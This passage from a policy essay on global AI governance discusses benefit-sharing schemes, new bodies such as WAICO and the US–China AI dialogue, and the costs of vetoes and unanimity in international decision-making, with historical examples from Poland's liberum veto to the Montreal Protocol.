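The host government might be tempted to seize a company that was becoming enormously rich or powerful. Bostrom hopes that politicians and wealthy people in the United States and abroad who owned shares would resist this. He also suggests placing some data centres in other countries, and letting American data centres run only while they kept receiving signed messages from enough foreign governments. If 12 countries held keys and the centres needed messages from at least five, it would take eight of them staying silent to shut the centres down.

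Bostrom describes the current situation as an imperfect version of his model, so the model would be quicker to set up than a new treaty organisation. But the United States can already block foreign investors or restrict their votes when it sees a threat to national security. It could also refuse to sell the best AI abroad, so a rival might buy shares and still keep building its own AGI. Bostrom thinks the chance to invest might make rivals race a little less hard. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, and thinks people may need to rethink governance altogether once it arrives.

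### A convention once AI starts to improve itself

Under Forethought's proposed convention, countries would wait until AI crossed agreed thresholds before deciding who could build more advanced AI, who would vote on it and who would get paid. They would draft treaties to settle these questions during a month-long American pause.

By then, governments would have clearer evidence of the danger, but a month is very little time. In 1945, delegates in San Francisco took two months to finish the UN Charter, although the great powers had drafted much of it the year before. Forethought thinks its plan might be feasible if countries can agree quickly enough, but isn't sure that the enforcement and technical details would work. The other countries would also have to bargain with a host that could end its pause at any time. They would be better prepared if they had agreed on draft treaties beforehand.

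### The United Nations and China's new organisation

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 experts summarise research and cannot make rules. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The dialogue is open to all UN members, and the General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body builds AI or distributes its profits. Bostrom wrote that the modest proposals in the UN's 2024 report, including one for such a panel, showed how far away a framework that could govern AGI remained.

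China has gone further by founding an organisation with members and votes. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Each member of WAICO has one vote on its council, which is meant to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, according to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Sytnik, who sits on Russia's expert council on BRICS, a group of large developing economies, adds that the organisation deals only with civilian AI. It has no mandate to build AGI or to restrain the armies and companies that might build it. Its members would coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects. Beijing has also promised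 5,000 training places to developing countries and a weather-warning system to 30 countries.

Equal votes may give WAICO's members less influence than they seem to. Sytnik points out that WAICO has no permanent independent body of scientific experts and no compulsory arbitration. Its agreement also sets no limit on how much of the budget one donor may provide. China, the largest AI power among the members, could therefore shape the agenda despite having no more votes than the others. No G7 or EU country has joined. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also stayed out, though they belong to BRICS or have close ties with it.

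By August, 38 countries had signed the WAICO agreement. China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The members have held their first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. It is less clear when the agreement takes legal effect. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the date as 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two.

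### The US–China dialogue

The two countries that lead in AI have also agreed to hold talks without the rest of the world. In September 2026, after President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name doesn't limit the talks to AI far beyond human ability, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

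On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

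At the start of December 2026, the dialogue offered a way to prevent misunderstandings, and the two governments had announced no joint limits on building AI. Any later deal between them might make everyone safer, since these two countries are the most likely to race. But it would also leave more than 190 other countries living under terms they hadn't negotiated.

### Benefits without a vote

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Suppose a company promises 10% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If the company earned $6 trillion, or 5% of that, it would owe about $2.5 trillion, or $300 for every person alive. Signing early costs little because the company may never make so much money. If it does, its owners may regret the promise, and by then they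 might be able to ignore a court order to pay.

Reserved equity, like the 10% in MacAskill's plan, can pay out at any level of profit. But a majority of voting shareholders can usually choose to reinvest all the profits, so a country with non-voting shares might wait decades for its first payment.

Governments and companies could also share services, such as free medical advice or cheap access to the best models. These could help people sooner than dividends, and companies might offer them for commercial reasons. Bostrom notes that an AGI company has an interest in providing some free tools, because people who feel left out may turn against it. If several companies compete, users will also get some of the benefits through lower prices. But suppliers can switch these services off.

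### Dividing by country, population or investment

The League of Nations gave each member one vote, according to KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024), and the UN General Assembly does the same. Other bodies weight votes by money. The table applies three rules for dividing a fund that pays out $1 trillion a year. It shows each country's share of the fund and, in brackets, the payment per inhabitant. The investment column assumes that every country invests in proportion to its economy.

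| Country | Equal shares for 193 countries | By population | By investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% ($15) | 4.2% ($120) | 26% ($750) |
| China | 0.5% ($4) | 17% ($120) | 17% ($120) |
| India | 0.5% ($4) | 18% ($120) | 3.5% ($24) |
| Nigeria | 0.5% ($22) | 2.9% ($120) | 0.25% ($10) |
| Luxembourg | 0.5% ($7,600) | 0.01% ($120) | 0.08% ($1,200) |

The American shares of population and output come from Bostrom, and the rest are rough estimates from recent statistics. If benefits were divided equally among countries, someone in Luxembourg would receive about 2,000 times as much as someone in India. If each country had one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN would form a majority with less than 5% of the world's people.

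Payments based on population are the fairest, because everyone receives the same amount. Votes based on population would give China and India over a third of the total, which the rich countries paying for the project would be unlikely to accept. Basing shares on investment makes it easier to raise money, but it gives Nigerians, who are among the poorest people in the table, far less per person than Americans.

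A project could use different rules to divide votes and money. It could give investors most of the votes while it needed their capital, and pay part of the profits to everyone equally. MacAskill's reserve, for example, mixes the country and population rules.

### Is inclusion cheap?

Some people argue that the details of such a division will hardly matter, because AI could make the world so rich. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times today's world output, or about $145,000 a year for each person if divided equally. Whoever controlled AI could therefore keep 99% and still make everyone rich by today's standards.

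Bostrom applies the argument to an economy that spans many galaxies. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave 0.1% of them to the existing population, each person could have about ten solar systems. Since AI companies already have many investors, he finds it plausible that at least one is generous enough.

The argument works well for wants that level off as income rises. Suppose a person's satisfaction is x/(1 + x), where x is their income as a multiple of today's average. Someone with today's average income has 50% of the maximum satisfaction. Ten times that income brings them to 91%, and a thousand times brings them to 99.9%. So if the economy were a thousand times larger and the population stayed the same, dividing 1% of the economy equally would give people most of the satisfaction that dividing all of it equally would.

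It fails for anyone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible, or as much of anything else as possible. For them, 1% of the resources achieves only 1% as much as all the resources would. This includes the bodhisattvas described earlier, the rare people who would fill distant galaxies with happy societies. If the rulers used their 99% for something worthless and outsiders used their 1% perfectly, the future would score about 0.01. If value grew with the square root of resources, it would score 0.1, still far from a mostly great future.

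Even a generous allowance might not include any right to use resources beyond Earth. People who wanted distant galaxies then could not trade for them, even if others cared little about them. If everyone had a tradable claim to these resources, people who were already content could sell theirs to people with more ambitious plans, and both would gain.

Bostrom adds that many people care about their position relative to others. A government that wants to be the most powerful in the world, or at least no weaker than its neighbour, won't be satisfied with ten times its present income. He also doubts that leaders will find talk of galaxies realistic enough to stop them taking desperate risks before superintelligence arrives. Shares they could own before then might reassure them more.

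### A gift that someone can withdraw

Payments made as a gift last only as long as the giver wants to continue them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a new leader cancels them for good. They would then have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. People who expect AI to lock in institutions for a very long time should therefore care more about who can cancel a benefit than about how large it is at first.

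The giver can also attach conditions. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and later co-founded WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in the American one. A country that depended on one power for AI would find it hard to refuse such demands.

Someone who holds a share by right can vote, sell the share, or sue if the payments stop. But legal rights have limits, because governments don't always keep their agreements. Bostrom notes that some American international agreements have been short-lived, such as the wartime atomic partnership with Britain and Canada. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share the work, but Congress ended most of the cooperation by law in 1946. In 1994, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances about its borders from Russia,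 the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

If one country had a decisive strategic advantage, no court could make it honour its shareholders' rights. Outsiders, like the junior members of a coalition, would need their own data centres or keys, and would have to get them before the leading country stopped needing their money or cooperation.

### Consent to a shared risk

Consent is another reason to include the whole world. If an American AGI project carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, about 96% of the people it endangered would live in other countries. They would have had no say in whether it went ahead, and under most plans they would receive only a small share of its benefits. Many people think it is wrong to expose others to grave danger without their consent, even when the risk is worth taking.

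One common reply is that people impose risks on each other all the time, as drivers do on pedestrians without asking permission. But drivers are usually pedestrians too, and in a democracy both can vote on traffic laws. A foreigner facing the risks of someone else's superintelligence has neither protection.

Nobody could ask all 8 billion people to agree individually, and a rule that let any one of them refuse would stop every project. In practice, consent would have to mean a fair process in which people or their representatives could accept or reject the risk. Signatories of a 2025 public statement proposed one such standard by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

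A fair process might also decide to go ahead. People with fatal diseases could reasonably want advanced AI sooner, and delay would harm them in a way they hadn't chosen either. So the argument supports giving people a say over the risk, but it doesn't establish what they would choose. It is also weaker for a country that would face the same danger from a rival's project whatever it did, though that country would still owe others an honest attempt to negotiate.

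Fairness is another reason to share the proceeds of AI with outsiders. Companies train AI on books, websites and images from all over the world, so people in every country have contributed to it, mostly without payment. This doesn't settle how much each country has earned, though.

Legitimacy matters partly because people are more likely to obey rules they helped make, but it also matters for its own sake. At the meeting where China launched WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Bostrom thinks countries might find an official partnership between governments more legitimate than a foreign corporation. He also points out that a national project that excludes 96% of humanity would serve inclusion and democracy poorly, so people who value these things should compare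 open investment with such a project as well as with an ideal world body.

### Governments would cast the votes

Giving every nation a seat would mean giving one to its government, however that government came to power. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, so one vote per country would split control almost evenly between them. Weighting votes by population would give autocracies more control, because V-Dem estimates that 72% of people live in them. That figure counts India as an autocracy, but others still class it as a democracy, which would lower the share to about 54%.

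An autocrat can't give consent for people who never chose him. The Chinese government would cast 17% of the votes on behalf of citizens who can't replace it, and it might use those votes to spread surveillance tools. WAICO accepts members regardless of their political system or values, according to Tehran Times, and they include Belarus, Cuba and Iran as well as Brazil and South Africa.

Excluding autocratic governments doesn't give their citizens a voice. An Iranian with little say at home would then have no say in the world's decisions about AI. On some questions, an autocrat's interests also overlap with his people's. He too could die if AI escaped control, so his vote on safety tests could protect them, although his vote on censorship would not.

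Some designs could bypass governments. A fund could pay individuals directly, as long as their rulers didn't tax the money away or block the accounts. Bostrom's plan would let individuals buy voting shares, though governments could forbid this or buy large stakes themselves. A world assembly could be made up of citizens chosen by lot, but members who feared arrest at home might not speak freely.

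It may also help to give every country a guaranteed income from AI, a right to inspect dangerous projects and a binding promise against conquest, while a smaller group of democracies decides how to build and use the technology. This would deny autocrats control over AI without abandoning the people they rule, but most of humanity would still have to trust the smaller group.

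## What do vetoes and deadlock cost when every country must agree?

Countries that don't want to trust a smaller group can refuse to take part unless every important decision needs their agreement. If all of them insist on this, each has a veto. Diplomats usually work by consensus, in which a decision passes if nobody formally objects, while strict unanimity needs everyone to vote in favour. Under either rule, one determined government can block a decision that all the others support.

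### Why agreement gets harder as a group grows

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal set out the law of the least ambitious programme. It holds that if governments act rationally, care only about their own gains and need everyone's consent, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz examine the scope of this claim in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*.

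Suppose each country has a limit on how strict an AI rule it will accept, and that limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (no rule) and 10. Under unanimity, the strictest rule that can pass equals the lowest limit of any country. For n countries this averages 10/(n + 1), which is 1 for nine countries and about 0.05 for the 193 members of the United Nations. If two-thirds of the votes were enough, nine countries could pass a rule with a strictness of 4 on average, and 193 countries could pass one of about 3.4. Adding countries therefore weakens the rule greatly under unanimity but only slightly under a two-thirds rule.

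Countries must accept or reject some proposals as written, without weakening them. If each member independently accepts such a proposal with 95% probability, all nine members of a group will accept it 63% of the time (0.95 to the ninth power), while all 193 members of a larger group will accept it about 0.005% of the time, or once in 20,000 attempts.

| Members | All accept, if each is 95% likely to | Two-thirds accept, if each is 95% likely to | Two-thirds accept, if each is 60% likely to |
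|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | over 99% | 48% |
| 27 | 25% | over 99% | 31% |
| 128 | 0.1% | over 99% | 6% |
| 193 | 0.005% | over 99% | 3% |

A large body with a two-thirds rule would pass nearly every popular proposal and reject nearly every one with lukewarm support. For all 193 countries to agree as often as the nine do, each would need to be about 99.8% likely to accept.

But governments don't decide independently. If the 193 countries followed ten regional leaders, and each leader had a 95% chance of accepting, everyone would agree about 60% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) uses the term "veto player" for any person or group that must agree before a change can happen. He argues that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, as they disagree more with one another, and as each becomes more united internally. Adding a veto player whose views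 lie between those of existing ones may make no difference. If a group making decisions about AI already contained France and Germany, adding Luxembourg would matter much less than adding China.

Vetoes also protect rules that already exist. Hovi and Sprinz point out that once a rule is in force, the country that most wanted it can veto its repeal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Once the sanctions were in place, no member could lift them alone, and most lasted until 2003.

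### How many people should have to agree?

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. They weighed the harm that others might impose on the person against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody consents to being harmed. But the time and effort rise steeply near unanimity, because each member can hold out for most of the gains. When only half the group has to agree, members can turn to someone else if one person asks for too much.

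An invented formula shows how the two costs combine. Let x be the share of the group that must agree and H the harm a person would expect if others could decide without any agreement:

Total cost = H × (1 − x) + 5/(1.05 − x)

When H is 100, the cost is lowest, at about 40, if 83% must agree. It is about 59 if half must agree and 100 under unanimity. When H is 1,000, the best share rises to about 98%. The cost of unanimity is then only slightly higher than that of the best rule, while the cost of a simple majority is about five times as high. Buchanan and Tullock likewise thought that people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights, and less demanding rules for most of what governments do.

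*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, acknowledges that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the cost of deciding matters, which explains the appeal of a single ruler. Control of AI could do enormous harm to people outside the deciding group, and this favours requiring many countries to agree. But the danger from AI may also grow while members bargain, and a formula with fixed costs leaves this out.

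### Paying reluctant countries to agree

Side payments can win over a country that would otherwise veto an agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth 1 to each of 192 countries and would cost a 193rd country 10. If the others pay it 11 between them, or about 0.06 each, everyone gains. But the 193rd country knows that its signature is worth 192 to the others, so it might demand 150.

Agreement is even harder if governments can hide what a treaty is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that if members' values are private and independent, the chance that they agree to a deal that would benefit the group overall approaches zero as the group grows, under very mild conditions. In a large group, one member's answer hardly affects whether the deal goes through, so each has reason to claim that it needs compensation. Suppose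 150 countries would gain 2 each and 43 would lose 1 each. The treaty is worth 257 overall, but if all 193 claim to lose 1, compensating them would take 193, and no country admits to a gain that could fund it.

Governments know much more about one another than this result assumes, and they can use pressure as well as money. In the 1980s, Britain was the European Community member most reluctant to limit pollution from power stations. Hovi and Sprinz describe how the other members won over Britain's allies with concessions until Britain was alone and gave way. Underdal later added that only countries an agreement can't do without have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect in 2005 although the United States had rejected it. Few countries could make an AI agreement useless by staying out, but the two that lead in AI are among them.

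### Poland's parliament

Poland-Lithuania applied unanimity about as strictly as any government has. Under the *liberum veto*, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament and cancel everything the session had passed. This first happened in 1652. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. Only one session succeeded during the reign of Augustus III (1733–1763).

In Poland, a single deputy's veto could paralyse the country, so foreign governments needed to bribe only one. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the veto in place. Reformers abolished it in the constitution of May 1791, but Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of Poland. Poland might have fallen to such neighbours anyway, but the veto had kept it from raising the taxes for a large army. A worldwide AI body would have the same weakness if a country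 that wanted to race ahead on AI could pay one poor member to object.

### The Baruch Plan and the Security Council

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. He insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which expected America's friends to outvote it, wanted to keep the veto and have the United States destroy its bombs first. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

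Dropping the veto clause might not have saved the plan. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft, thought the clause pointless because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the Americans would have kept theirs while inspectors toured Soviet territory. The two countries' distrust probably mattered more than the voting rule, but they couldn't take even a first step without a rule both would accept.

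The five permanent members of the Security Council have cast roughly 300 vetoes since 1946, more than two-thirds of them by the United States and by Russia or the Soviet Union. On 25 February 2022, the day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion, though 11 of the 15 members voted for it. The number of vetoes understates their effect, because governments often drop a proposal they expect a permanent member to block.

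The Security Council's designers wanted to keep the great powers in the UN and to stop the UN from going to war against any of them. All five permanent members still belong, whereas the United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy left it. The veto therefore probably helped to keep a forum for talks open, but it also makes the Council useless whenever a great power is the aggressor.

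### Trade judges whom one country could block

When every country must agree, much depends on what happens if they can't. Under the trade rules before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

But appointing judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body still needs consensus. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers and created obligations that members had never accepted. The body needs three judges to hear a case. In December 2019 it fell to one, and by the end of 2020 it had none. A government that loses a case can still appeal, and the ruling is then left unsettled because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

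About 130 members of the World Trade Organization repeatedly asked to fill the seats on its Appellate Body. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others set up their own arbitration system for appeals, which more countries have since joined. The veto gave the United States a way to press a complaint that had some basis, but it also let one country disable a court that most others wanted.

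### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, have discussed rules for these weapons since 2014, and they decide by consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. In March 2026 the chair of the expert talks warned that technology would overtake the discussions, according to bdnews24 (2026).

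A United Nations transcript shows that the experts did adopt a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years' work, and that it contained elements for a possible agreement. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that by then more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis.

When the members met in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), Russia was the country that blocked formal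 negotiations.

The meeting ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two more years to develop an agreement on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, but this large majority had little effect on the outcome.

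This is close to what Underdal's law predicts. But consensus under the same convention has also produced firm rules. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Few generals thought they needed such lasers, whereas several armies regard autonomy as vital.

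Governments could also negotiate elsewhere without the reluctant countries. In 1997, a group of governments frustrated by weak rules on landmines wrote their own treaty, which more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave. A treaty without the main military powers can be strict, but its members may abandon it when one of those powers threatens them.

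### Wide agreements that worked

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began in 1987 with 24 countries and the European Community. It required countries to halve their use of the most important ozone-destroying chemicals within about a decade. It could take effect once ratified by 11 countries that together used two-thirds of these chemicals, so no single small country could hold it up. Members would restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from the early 1990s, a fund to help pay for substitutes.

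By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. A two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds even the members that voted against it. In practice members have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because reluctant countries knew that the others could outvote them.

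Few companies made these chemicals, though, and they had substitutes to sell. A country that gave up the best AI would have no substitute for the military and economic power it might bring. The arrangement also dealt with a danger that grew slowly and that scientists could measure.

Powerful countries gave up less in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others ratified it. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the rest promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. About 190 countries have joined the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

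The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members could choose to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995 without a formal vote because everyone knew a majority was in favour. A lasting commitment is easier to accept after 25 years of experience than at the start. But the treaty's review conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed statement. The treaty survived because it already bound its members, and it might have lapsed if they had needed consensus to renew it every five years.

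### Avoiding unanimity

Weighted voting gives a veto only to the biggest contributors. At the International Monetary Fund, the American veto described earlier rests on about 16.5% of the votes. In 2010 the members agreed to double their contributions and give emerging economies more votes, but the reform could not take effect until the US Congress approved it in December 2015. The Fund kept lending during the delay because its ordinary decisions need only a majority. MacAskill's coalition plan also sets a higher threshold for major decisions, which would need two-thirds of the votes, while the rest would need a simple majority.

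When the European Community required unanimity, talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled in the late 1980s. Hovi and Sprinz report that an ambitious standard became possible after the Community switched to majority voting. For most laws, the EU now requires support from 55% of member states representing 65% of its population, and at least four countries must vote against a proposal to block it, so neither the small countries nor the three biggest can control the result alone.

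The EU still needs unanimity on foreign policy and new members, but governments have found ways around it. In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. In December 2025 the EU used an emergency clause, which needs only a qualified majority, to freeze Russia's central bank assets indefinitely. Otherwise all member states would have had to agree to renew the freeze every six months.

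Countries don't always use majority voting when the rules allow it. In one database of environmental agreements, formal rules specify unanimity or consensus for 47% of decisions, but Hovi and Sprinz report that countries use one or the other for 79%. Outvoting a government achieves little if it then ignores the decision or leaves. The International Whaling Commission, which needs a three-quarters majority to change its main rules, voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling. Norway lodged an objection that exempted it and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left in 2019.

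Countries can instead start a small club and let others join later. Six countries founded what became the EU, which now has 27 members, and 23 countries signed the trade agreement that grew into the WTO, which has 166. In the earlier example, the chance that everyone accepts is 63% with nine founders, and each later country decides only whether to join. But newcomers have to accept rules written for the founders. A club for AI would also have to persuade its most dangerous rival to join, or at least not to race, while the club was still small.

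### Why keep a veto at all?

A veto protects a country from decisions it could never reverse. If 129 of the UN's 193 members voted to hand military control of the planet to one AI system, the other 64 could not withdraw the way Japan left the whaling commission. Many governments would refuse to join a world body that could overrule them in this way, so it may need a veto to include every country.

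Vetoes also make promises more believable. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, political scientists usually hold that systems with many veto players can commit to a policy more easily but find it harder to adapt. Poor countries that receive a share of AI's profits would want as many countries as possible to have a veto over cancelling the payments. But the same rigidity could be disastrous for the safety rules, which must keep up with the technology.

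Opponents of vetoes reply that the earlier argument about consent also counts against vetoes, because a country that blocks a limit on dangerous AI exposes everyone else to a risk they never accepted.

### When decisions are fast and permanent

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies how large a majority a group should require to approve an irreversible project. In its basic model, a simple majority is best when the group must decide at once. If the group can wait until members learn more about how the project will affect them, the best threshold is between about 64% and 67%, whatever the number of voters. One reason is that the best projects pass immediately, so those that come back for a second vote are worse on average and should need more votes to pass.

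In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) model a group that votes repeatedly on whether to leave an existing arrangement and cannot return once it leaves. Suppose staying gives each person 0.5 a year. Leaving gives 1 to those who benefit that year and nothing to the rest. On average 40% benefit, but this year everyone would. If each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, leaving now is worth 1 per person this year and 3.6 for all later years, or 4.6 in total. Staying for good is worth 5, so leaving would be a mistake even though everyone would gain this year.

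Under simple majority rule, the group may leave anyway, because people see little point in holding out if they expect others to vote to leave soon. Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can be far worse than setting it too high. They also suggest making either choice final only if it wins by a set margin, and voting again otherwise.

In these models, waiting leaves people no worse off, but with AI the danger may grow during the wait. Suppose an unregulated race carries a 1% risk of disaster each month. Two more years of talks, like those agreed in Geneva, would mean a 21% chance of disaster before anyone decided anything, and twelve years would mean 76%. If AI progress ran ten times faster than now, as in the earlier projections, AI would advance as much during two years of talks as it would in twenty years at today's pace.

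Protection against being outvoted matters more for steps that nobody can undo, such as permanently setting a superintelligence's goals or dividing up the resources of space. Delaying these steps by a few years would do harm, since people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, but a permanent mistake would be far worse. Speed matters more for stopping a dangerous system, because delay could allow an irreversible catastrophe, while an unnecessary pause can be lifted later. Requiring everyone's consent for both would let the most reckless country block a pause.

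Even permanent steps don't need strict unanimity. Under a four-fifths rule, it would take 39 of 193 countries to block a proposal, so no single government could demand concessions by threatening a veto. The 39 smallest countries have less than 1% of the world's people, so a second test based on population, like the EU's, would stop them from blocking proposals on their own.

A pause should be easy to start, but no country should be able to start one alone. If each of 193 countries had a 2% chance of calling a needless pause in a given year, the rate assumed earlier for kill switches, the chance of at least one needless pause that year would be about 98%. Requiring ten countries to agree would cut this to less than 1% if they acted independently, though allies might act together. Each pause could also end after a few months unless a larger group voted to extend it.

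Governments could settle much of this before an emergency, as the WTO did when it made rulings take effect by default. A treaty could start a pause automatically when AI crossed a measured threshold and end it only when two-thirds of the members agreed. Deadlock would prolong the pause, and countries that wanted to resume development would have to persuade enough of the others. The United States and China would have to accept this default in advance, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.
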